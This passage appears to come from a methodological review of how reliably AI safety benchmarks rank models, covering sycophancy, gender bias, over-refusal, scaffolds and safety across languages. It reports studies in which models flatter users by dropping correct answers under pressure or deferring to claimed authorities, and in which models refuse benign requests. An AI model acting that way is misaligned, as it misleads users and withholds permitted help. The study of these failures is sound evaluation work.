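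Under four of the six civil lines, the share of Sonnet 4.6's replies with written calculations rose from 15% to between 70% and 91%, and at least 84% of those replies ended with the correct answer. The user's comment mainly prompted Sonnet 4.6 to check its work, whereas Haiku usually changed its answer without showing any calculation. Counting every changed answer as sycophancy would penalise Sonnet 4.6 for correcting itself.

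### A comparison that changes two things

SycoLens separates opinions from disputes, but its lines differ both in whether they name an answer and in how they express confidence. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of naming an answer in an audit of SycEval, a benchmark that compares objections raised before a model answers with those raised afterwards. Fanous and colleagues, who created SycEval, found sycophancy rates on mathematics questions of 61.75% for early objections and 56.52% for late ones, and attributed the difference to timing. They found no significant difference on medical questions.

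An early objection has to name an answer, because the model hasn't given one to object to. SycEval uses four strengths of objection, and at the two weakest, the late version says only that the model is wrong. The conditions therefore differ in both timing and naming. Gupta and colleagues added the missing condition, a late objection that names an answer, and tested three small open models. They measured how often a model's final answer matched the user's, in percentage points:

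| Model and format | Effect of naming | Effect of early timing | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, multiple choice | 45.7 | −14.3 | 31.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, multiple choice | 48.9 | −33.1 | 15.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, multiple choice | 14.1 | 20.2 | 34.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, free replies | 26.8 | −14.4 | 12.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, free replies | 15.1 | 5.7 | 20.8 |

The last column shows the difference an evaluator would find by comparing SycEval's two conditions without the added condition. All five values are positive, which suggests early objections are more persuasive, but with naming held constant they were less persuasive in three of the five cases, and the last timing effect was not statistically significant. The effect of naming an answer was at least 14.1 points in every case. It reached 49.5 points for the weakest objection in Llama's free replies, but was only a few points, and not significant,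 at the two strengths where SycEval's late objections already name an answer.

The combined comparison also ranks the models misleadingly. On multiple choice, ranking by the sum gives Qwen3-4B, Qwen2.5-3B and then Llama, while ranking by the effect of naming gives the reverse order.

More data can't repair this. If N is the effect of naming and T the effect of timing, then for each model:

observed contrast = N + T + error

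Adding items reduces only the error, so an unlimited test would measure N + T perfectly. Shrinkage would move each model's sum towards the average sum. Neither would show that Qwen2.5-3B's 31.4 points combine a large positive effect with a negative one, while Qwen3-4B's 34.3 points combine two positive effects. A hierarchical model couldn't separate the effects either, because naming and timing always change together and the data determine only their total. Any split would come from the prior. Averaging over new wordings wouldn't help if every early objection named an answer and every late one didn't. The evaluator needs a condition that changes only naming or only timing.

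Gupta and colleagues don't claim to know how much of SycEval's published gap is due to naming. That gap averages all four strengths, and SycEval tested proprietary models, while Gupta and colleagues tested small open ones. The audit shows that SycEval's comparison can't isolate the effect of timing, but not what the result for the proprietary models would have been if it had.

The position of a formatting instruction can also affect models differently. On 36 questions that both models had answered correctly, Qwen2.5-3B's rate of giving in to the user's objection rose by 19.0 points when the instruction to reply with one letter was moved from the objection to the original question, while Qwen3-4B's fell by 7.8. This 27-point change in the gap between them could reverse the order of two models that were quite far apart. The instruction's wording differed slightly between the two positions,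 and the sample was small, but the difference between the models was statistically significant. With free replies and identical wording in both positions, moving the instruction lowered Llama's rate by 5.1 points and had almost no effect on Qwen3-4B's.

### Users and other authorities

A claim's effect on a model can depend on who makes it. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) gave eight models the same wrong answer, credited either to a "verified source" or to a user claiming expertise. Attributing it to the source led seven models to abandon 45% to 88% of the answers they had previously got right. Most models followed the source more than the user, but OLMo-2 responded about equally to both, and neither attribution raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate of wrong answers.

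Kumar and Chopra also looked for a difference inside the open models. They identified a pattern of internal activity associated with each type of claim and removed it while the model was answering. In Qwen3.5, removing the source pattern reduced agreement with the source's wrong answers by 70 points and with the user's by 17. Removing the user pattern reduced agreement with the source's wrong answers by 11 points and with the user's by 42. In GPT-OSS and OLMo-3.1, removing a pattern also had a larger effect on the matching type of claim. This is good evidence that the two kinds of deference are partly separate within a model, but Kumar and Chopra don't report how well the two kinds rank models. Their comparison also changes more than the speaker, since the source is "verified" while the user is only "pretty sure".

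### A strong average effect without a ranking

*Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, tested the simpler change of rewording questions as statements. The researchers wrote 40 debatable questions, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds, and turned each into ten statements that made the same claim or its opposite. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each answered every version ten times. Two language models graded the answers for sycophancy on a scale from 0 to 15.

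Answers to questions showed almost no sycophancy. Responses to statements scored 24 percentage points of the scale higher, and their scores rose further when the user expressed more certainty. Having a model rewrite the user's statement as a question before answering reduced sycophancy more than telling it not to be sycophantic.

These results are weak evidence of which of the three models is most affected by the change from question to statement. The statistical analysis estimates a separate average level for each model but a single effect of phrasing for all three, so it has no equivalent of the b(m) term in the logistic model. GPT-4o had the highest average sycophancy, but that average measures how sycophantic it is overall, not how much phrasing changes its sycophancy. The graders also differed by almost as much as GPT-4o differed from GPT-5, and both graders were among the models under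 test. Forty questions are enough to establish a large average effect, but a ranking would also require checking whether either grader scores its own answers differently.

Huang, Fu and Ren (2026), in *SyPS*, measured variation across prompts directly. They gave nine open models three sets of social questions, each in eight versions. One version was neutral, six added cues such as confidence or distress, and one asked for an independent judgment. If a model's answers to an item are sycophantic in k of the eight versions, its sensitivity score is:

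k × (8 − k) ÷ 28

This is the share of pairs of versions in which one answer is sycophantic and the other isn't. It is 0 when all or none of the answers are sycophantic, and it peaks at 0.57 when half are.

Sensitivity did not simply rise or fall with sycophancy under the neutral prompt. On open-ended advice questions, for example, several models were often sycophantic whatever the cue. Part of this pattern follows from the formula, because a model that nearly always agrees can't have a high sensitivity score. Like a flip rate, the score also includes random changes and doesn't distinguish the direction of a change. SyPS shows that one neutral test doesn't fully measure sycophancy. It doesn't show whether the cues reorder the models, because it reports no correlation between rankings under different cues.

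### Reading a published table

In *PARROT*, Celebi and colleagues gave 22 models 1,302 multiple-choice questions, then repeated each question with a supposed expert endorsing a wrong option. GPT-5 chose that option 4% of the time, and Qwen 2.5-1.5B chose it 94% of the time. With this many questions, the standard error of each rate is at most 1.4 percentage points, so a reader can be confident that these two models respond very differently to the expert's claim.

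GPT-4, at 80%, and Gemma-3-4b, at 79%, are effectively tied in the table. But these figures are level scores, which include cases where the model would have chosen the wrong option anyway. GPT-4 answered 72% of the plain questions correctly and Gemma 48%. If their mistakes were spread evenly over the three wrong options, they would have chosen the expert's option about 9% and 17% of the time without the claim. GPT-4's contrast would then be 71 points and Gemma's 62.

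The number of items can overstate the amount of independent evidence. *SycoBench-600* (Sinha, 2026) evaluated seven models on 600 items drawn from only 272 distinct question stems. For a rate near 50%, the standard error would be 2 percentage points with 600 independent items and 3 with 272. Readers should also check whether all models answered the same items, although using different items doesn't always change the ranking much. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) first scored each of five models on the questions that model had answered correctly, then on only the questions all five had answered correctly. It reports rank correlations between the two sets of scores of 1.00 for single-turn tests and 0.90 for longer conversations, although individual rates changed by up to 22.5 percentage points. However, the two rankings share some answers, which makes agreement more likely.

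The variation across confidence levels in SycoLens gives a rough idea of how large a gap between two models should be to hold across wordings. If each model's effect varies by 6 points from one wording to another, the difference between two models varies by about 8.5. When a test uses only one wording, a gap of less than about 17 points might not hold for a user who sounds more or less certain. *PARROT* has 13 wordings but uses each in only one subject, so a reader can't tell whether a model reacts to the phrase or to the subject. SycoBench-600 uses three paraphrases of every type of pressure, so it better supports claims about how a model responds to other phrasings.

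The number of models greatly affects how well we can judge whether two tests agree, though it matters little for comparing two of the models. If two rankings of seven models had a correlation of zero, the 95% interval would run from about −0.75 to 0.75. With 22 models it would still run from about −0.42 to 0.42, and with three models a correlation is practically useless.

A table ranks models only for the kind of pressure it tests, even if it includes enough models, items and wordings. Based on the results for the moral stories in SycoLens, a buyer whose users tend to state opinions would have reason to avoid GPT-5-mini, while a buyer whose users mostly say that an answer seems wrong would have more reason to avoid Haiku 4.5.

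## Rankings of models on social bias, refusal and other safety measures

SycoLens ranked the same models differently depending on how the user applied pressure. Tests of social bias also rank models differently, but most are so noisy on current models that the cause is hard to establish. Guey and colleagues gave ten frontier models ten tests of gender bias about occupations, with 12 to 40 items each. Scores are positive when a model favours men or follows the stereotype and negative when it favours women.

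| Test | What the model does | Average score | Split-half reliability | Between-model share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoBias | Works out whom a pronoun refers to | 0.27 | 0.57 | 0.06 |
| Hiring | Picks one of two equal candidates | −0.37 | 0.56 | 0.12 |
| Marked Personas | Describes a person | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.04 |
| BiasAsker | Compares two groups | near 0 | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| BiasLab | Agrees or disagrees with mirrored statements | −0.38 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
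| OpinionQA | Answers a survey about work | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| BOLD | Continues a text, scored for sentiment | −0.04 | −0.09 | 0.03 |
| Reference Letters | Writes letters of recommendation | −0.04 | −0.23 | 0.00 |
| BBQ | Answers questions that the text leaves open | near 0 | −0.87 | 0.005 |
| Discrim-Eval | Decides the same case under a male and a female name | 0.00 | −1.89 | 0.00 |

Discrim-Eval and BiasLab are clearly contrasts, because each compares answers to two versions of the same item. Hiring, BBQ, BiasAsker and OpinionQA each score a single answer. The other four are harder to classify, because their original versions compare texts or sentences about different groups, but Guey and colleagues reduce each item to one signed score.

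Neither of the two clear contrasts ranks the models reliably, as expected from the algebra for a panel of similar models. BBQ and OpinionQA, which score single answers, are no more reliable, so scoring a single answer doesn't guarantee a reliable ranking. BBQ's ranking is unreliable because the models nearly always give the neutral answer. BiasAsker has the same problem, and its reliability of 0.39 comes almost entirely from Gemini 3 Flash, which called the two groups equal only 45% of the time, compared with 98% for the median model.

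### Bias in every model, but no order

On BiasLab, all ten models favoured women, with scores from −0.17 to −0.55. The average of −0.38 is about 11 standard errors from zero, so the test clearly detects bias. The scores have a standard deviation of 0.106 across models. If the reliability is 0.11, the standard deviation is only 0.036 for the true scores and 0.10 for the error. Most true scores would then lie between about −0.46 and −0.31. Every model would be biased in the same direction, but the test would put about 18 of the 45 pairs of models in the wrong order, according to the formula for ranking errors. WinoBias, the most reliable of the ten tests, would still put about 10 pairs in the wrong order.

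Guey and colleagues repeated the Hiring test with candidates from elite and working-class backgrounds. The models picked the working-class candidate in 273 of 278 decisions. This clearly establishes the average tendency, but the other five decisions are far too few to rank ten models.

The shares in the last column of the table are for single items, and none exceeds 0.12. For Marked Personas, the Spearman-Brown formula converts the single-item share of 0.04 to a reliability of about 0.6 over its 40 items, but the split-half estimate is 0.39. Such a large difference between two estimates from the same data is a sign that both are imprecise.

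### Reading a negative reliability

Reliability is a share of variance, so its true value can't be negative, but an estimate of it can be. The correlation between two halves of a test is negative when the models' total scores vary less than they would if the halves were unrelated. This can easily happen by chance if the models have almost the same true score.

With ten models, the correlation between two unrelated halves will fall between −0.63 and 0.63 in 95% of cases. Before correction for test length, the correlations for Discrim-Eval (−0.49) and WinoBias (0.40) are both within that range. Discrim-Eval's negative value is therefore no reason to think that one half of the test measures the opposite of the other. The interval for Hiring, which has only 12 items, runs from −0.54 to 0.97. Overall, the negative values are no evidence of a ranking, and the two highest values are weak evidence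 of one.

Guey and colleagues calculate that reaching a reliability of 0.80 would take about 38 items for Hiring, 248 for Marked Personas and 1,000 for BiasLab. These figures are uncertain because they are calculated from uncertain reliabilities. If Hiring's true reliability were 0.20 instead of the estimated 0.56, the test would need 192 items.

### Noise or different kinds of bias

Guey and colleagues used Kendall's W to check whether the tests agree on a ranking. W is 1 when all rankings are identical and averages 1 divided by the number of rankings when they are unrelated. For eight tests, W was 0.07, below the average of about 0.12 expected by chance. The rankings showed no sign of agreement, but little agreement was possible with reliabilities this low.

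Guey and colleagues then added six older or smaller models, which raised the reliability of Marked Personas to 0.71, BiasLab to 0.22 and OpinionQA to 0.13. Agreement among six tests was still no better than chance (W = 0.13). The researchers conclude that the tests probably measure different kinds of bias, because agreement did not improve when noise fell.

Noise in the tests weakens this argument. Even if all six measured exactly the same bias, the three tests with known positive reliabilities would correlate with one another at only 0.40, 0.30 and 0.17, by the attenuation formula. If the other three had no reliability, W would be about 0.21, compared with 0.17 by chance. A study of 16 models could not detect such a small difference.

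Second, they argue that the direction of bias depends on the format. The models favoured women when they had to choose a candidate or judge a statement, but followed male stereotypes when they described people or interpreted pronouns. This is good evidence that an audit's result depends on the question format, but it doesn't show that the ranking of models does too. If forcing a choice moved every model's score towards women by the same amount, the average would change sign but the order would stay the same.

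The ranking also depends on what "more biased" means. Guey and colleagues ranked models by the size of their bias in either direction. When they ranked by signed bias instead, W rose to 0.21, close to significance (p = 0.09), because some models lean towards women on several tests. Even with perfect data, an auditor who wants to protect female applicants might therefore prefer a different model from one who wants equal treatment.

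Claude Sonnet 4 declined every question in the gender version of Hiring, so it had no score and was left out of the rankings, although declining to choose an applicant by name is arguably the right response. The age versions of the tests agreed more than chance would predict (W = 0.32, p = 0.012), but only seven models had a score on every test. The agreement was no longer significant once Guey and colleagues left out the two tests on which models barely differed.

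### Changes when a scaffold is added

Many products run a language model inside a *scaffold*, software that splits up a task, passes the parts to the model and combines the results. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models with and without three scaffolds on four safety benchmarks, collecting about 60,000 scored responses. The change in a model's score when a scaffold is added is also a contrast.

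The scaffold with the largest effects, called map-reduce, has the model break a question into sub-questions, answer each one separately and then combine the answers. These are the percentages of sycophancy questions on which five models resisted the user's opinion:

| Model | Without scaffold | With map-reduce | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0 | 32.2 | −16.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6 | 30.4 | −4.2 |
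| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2 | 33.4 | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5 | 45.8 | 3.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0 | 29.8 | 18.8 |

The average change is only 0.4 points, so an experimenter would find no overall effect, but the changes have a standard deviation of 12.9 points across models. With about 500 questions per condition, each change has a standard error of about 2.9 points if the errors are independent. The reliability is therefore about (166 − 9)/166, or 0.95. The contrast separates the models very well despite having no clear average effect, which is the reverse of the reliability paradox.

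Most of that reliability comes from Opus and Llama. The changes of the other three models differ by only 7.5 points, and five models are too few for a precise estimate. The changes also correlate strongly with the starting scores (−0.89). Sampling error can't explain a correlation that strong, because it accounts for only about 2% of the variance in the starting scores. Without the scaffold, the scores ranged over 38 points, but with it all the models except GPT-5.2 scored between 29.8% and 33.4%. A buyer who plans to use map-reduce would learn more from the scores with the scaffold than from the changes.

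Gringras looked for an explanation in the sub-questions. In these tests, the user describes their background and views before asking for an opinion. Opus repeated some of those views in its sub-questions for 50% of items, compared with 26% for Llama. Opus resisted the user's opinion 19% of the time when it repeated those views and 46% of the time when it didn't. This analysis was exploratory, and the items where a model repeats the user's views may differ from the rest in other ways.

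### Multiple choice and open answers

Gringras also gave five of the models the same questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form. On 60 BBQ items, the gap between the highest and lowest scores was 6.7 points with multiple choice and 2.5 with open answers. Each score is based on 120 responses, so a multiple-choice score near 94% has a standard error of about 2 points, and even the larger gap gives little information about the order of the models.

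When the models gave open answers, only 5 of the 600 responses counted as unsafe, which left almost no basis for ranking them. Three of the five came from Llama and one each from GPT-5.2 and Mistral, so Llama would have tied with the other two if two of its unsafe responses had been safe.

On sycophancy, the answer format changed which model came first. GPT-5.2 led Opus 57% to 42% with multiple choice, but Opus led 75% to 60% with open answers. A program scored the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the open ones, so the reversal could come from the models' behaviour, the scoring or both. Either way, a buyer cannot assume that a published ranking in one format will hold in the other.

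### A composite score from five models

Gringras used generalizability theory to estimate how well a single safety score, averaged from all these results, ranks models. The analysis treated the benchmarks and scaffolds as samples of those an evaluator might have chosen. The generalizability coefficient was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879.

The estimate converts to a 67% chance of putting two random models in the right order, with an interval from 50% to 89%. The composite might therefore rank models no better than a coin toss, or it might rank them fairly well. The interval is evidence against near-perfect reliability, but it doesn't justify calling the composite worthless, and a developer can't cite it as evidence that the composite works.

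The interval is wide mainly because only five models had complete data. If scores are normally distributed, the true variance could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to eight times an estimate based on five values. Gringras calculated the interval by resampling the five models with replacement, and a typical resample contains only three or four different ones. Other reasonable analyses gave coefficients of 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark and 0.37 with all six models, both with intervals that start at zero.

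Despite the low estimate for the composite, a single benchmark can separate models clearly. Opus resisted the user's opinion on 49% of the sycophancy questions and Llama on 11%, a difference of more than ten standard errors. The composite is unreliable mostly because models that do well on one benchmark often do less well on another. This interaction between model and benchmark made up about 59% of the variance, excluding fixed differences in difficulty. Adding more questions to the same four benchmarks would hardly help. Gringras estimates that even a design with 12 benchmarks and 8 scaffolds would reach a coefficient of only 0.51.

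### How reliable a refusal contrast would be

A refusal contrast is the refusal rate for harmful requests minus the rate for harmless ones. It can show problems that the overall refusal rate does not. Weidener and colleagues found that the contrast was 65% lower for Claude Opus 4.7 than for earlier versions, and that the model was no better at detecting dual-use requests. Presumably the main change was that it refused more benign requests.

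There seems to be no published estimate of how reliably a refusal contrast ranks a panel of models, but published refusal rates allow a rough calculation. RefusalBench has 47 dual-use and 47 benign prompts, and each model answers every prompt five times. Suppose a model refuses 50% of the dual-use prompts and 10% of the benign ones, and always treats the same prompt in the same way. Repeated answers then add no information, and the standard error of the contrast is:

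√((0.5 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.9) ÷ 47) = 0.085, or 8.5 points

An evaluator who counted all 235 answers of each kind as independent would get 3.8 points, which is far too small in this case. With an error of 8.5 points, the reliability depends on the panel:

| Spread of true contrasts (points) | Reliability |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 0.58 |
| 25 | 0.90 |

The 19 models in RefusalBench differ by more than 5 points. Grok 4.20 had a contrast of 79 points, while Kimi K2.6's was at most 15. Three other models refused only 0.6% of all prompts, so their contrasts were at most 2 points. Even if the remaining 14 models all had the same contrast, the observed standard deviation would be at least 16 points, which implies a reliability of at least about 0.7. The first two rows of the table may be more realistic for a choice between a few well-calibrated models.

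Gringras's data suggest an even higher reliability. The study's refusal benchmark has 125 harmful and 375 harmless prompts. The models refused 31% of the harmless prompts on average, and Llama 4 refused 94% of the harmful ones. At rates like these, the contrast has a standard error of 3.2 points. The six models' overall accuracy ranged over 33 points. If they all refused about the same share of harmful prompts, their refusal rates for harmless prompts must have ranged over about 44 points. That corresponds to a standard deviation of about 18 points, which would give the contrast a reliability of about 0.97.

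Refusal contrasts may be more reliable than many sycophancy contrasts, because the refusal rates for benign and harmful requests need not be positively correlated across models. Al Hasan and Biswas treat refusing benign requests and complying with harmful ones as separate failures and measure each. If the two refusal rates were uncorrelated and each had a reliability of 0.90, their difference would also have a reliability of 0.90. In the 20-model sycophancy example, the two conditions correlated at 0.93, and subtraction removed most of the differences between models. The advantage of refusal contrasts shrinks if a panel includes some models that refuse nearly everything and others that refuse almost nothing, as RefusalBench's panel does.

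High reliability can also come from one condition alone. Weidener and colleagues wrote a separate set of 15 requests that any well-aligned model should refuse, and seven models refused them every time. If an evaluator used these as the harmful condition, the contrast would rank those seven only by how rarely they refuse benign requests. Overall accuracy in Gringras's benchmark has a different bias, because the benchmark contains three times as many harmless prompts as harmful ones. A model therefore loses three times as much for refusing an extra 10% of harmless requests as for answering an extra 10% of harmful ones.

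These reliabilities count only the choice of prompts and the randomness of the answers as error. Weidener and colleagues tested 36 prompts under four other system prompts, the general instructions a model receives before the user's request. The refusal rates of two Anthropic models varied by at most 6.7 points, but those of three other models varied by 27 to 87 points. Such a shift cancels in the contrast only if it is equal for harmful and harmless requests. Otherwise, a ranking that is reliable under one system prompt may not hold under another.

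### Safety across languages

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, found some of the most stable contrasts in this field. They gave 61 configurations of 16 models the same 315 harmful prompts in ten languages. A configuration is a model with particular sampling settings, such as its temperature. Each one answered every prompt ten times in each language, for a total of 1.9 million responses. The statistical model is:

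log-odds of a safe answer = α(i) × [θ(j) + δ(jL) − β(i) − γ(L) − τ(iL)]

Here θ(j) is the safety of configuration j, and δ(jL) is how much safer or less safe it is in language L. The difficulty of prompt i is β(i), the difficulty that language L adds to every prompt is γ(L), and any further difficulty of prompt i in language L is τ(iL). The factor α(i) describes how sharply prompt i separates safe from unsafe models. For English, δ, γ and τ are set to zero, so θ is a level score in English and δ is a contrast between another language and English.

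The split-half reliability was 0.995 for θ, a level, and 0.904 for τ, its contrast. τ ranks prompts, identifying requests that models in general handle less safely in, say, Swahili than in English, so its reliability doesn't show that a contrast can rank models well. Each τ is based on 610 responses, and some values are extreme. The Bengali version of a prompt about how to hot-wire a car asks how to warm one up, and its τ was 8.2, while the median size of τ was 0.46. Outliers like this can raise the correlation between two halves considerably.

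The evidence that δ, the contrast between models, is stable is also strong. Zhang and colleagues compared different sampling settings of the same model and found an intraclass correlation of 0.977 for δ, slightly lower than the 0.997 for θ. The correlation for δ is high mainly because its true values are widely spread. The estimates of δ had a standard deviation of 0.38, while those for different settings of one model typically differed by 0.04.

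Simple subtraction gives the same result for Grok, so the finding doesn't depend on the statistical model. Without reasoning, Grok configurations gave unsafe answers to 35.4% of prompts in English and 18.8% in Bengali, a difference of 16.6 points. With reasoning, the rates were 10.0% and 6.8%, a difference of 3.2 points. Each configuration gave 3,150 answers per language, so the sampling error in its contrast is only about 1 point. A sycophancy test with a true spread of 2 points and 400 answers per condition has both a smaller spread and more sampling error.

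However, each model's settings were all tested on the same prompts, so a buyer can't tell from an intraclass correlation of 0.977 whether the ranking would hold on new ones. A second dataset, XSafety, gives a rough indication, although it shares only four of the ten languages and each configuration answered its prompts only once. On the first dataset, 22 of 61 configurations were least safe in English, including all 16 Grok configurations. On XSafety, 22 of 53 were, with eight fewer Grok configurations and eight more from OpenAI's GPT family. Some models were again least safe in English on the new prompts, but not entirely the same ones.
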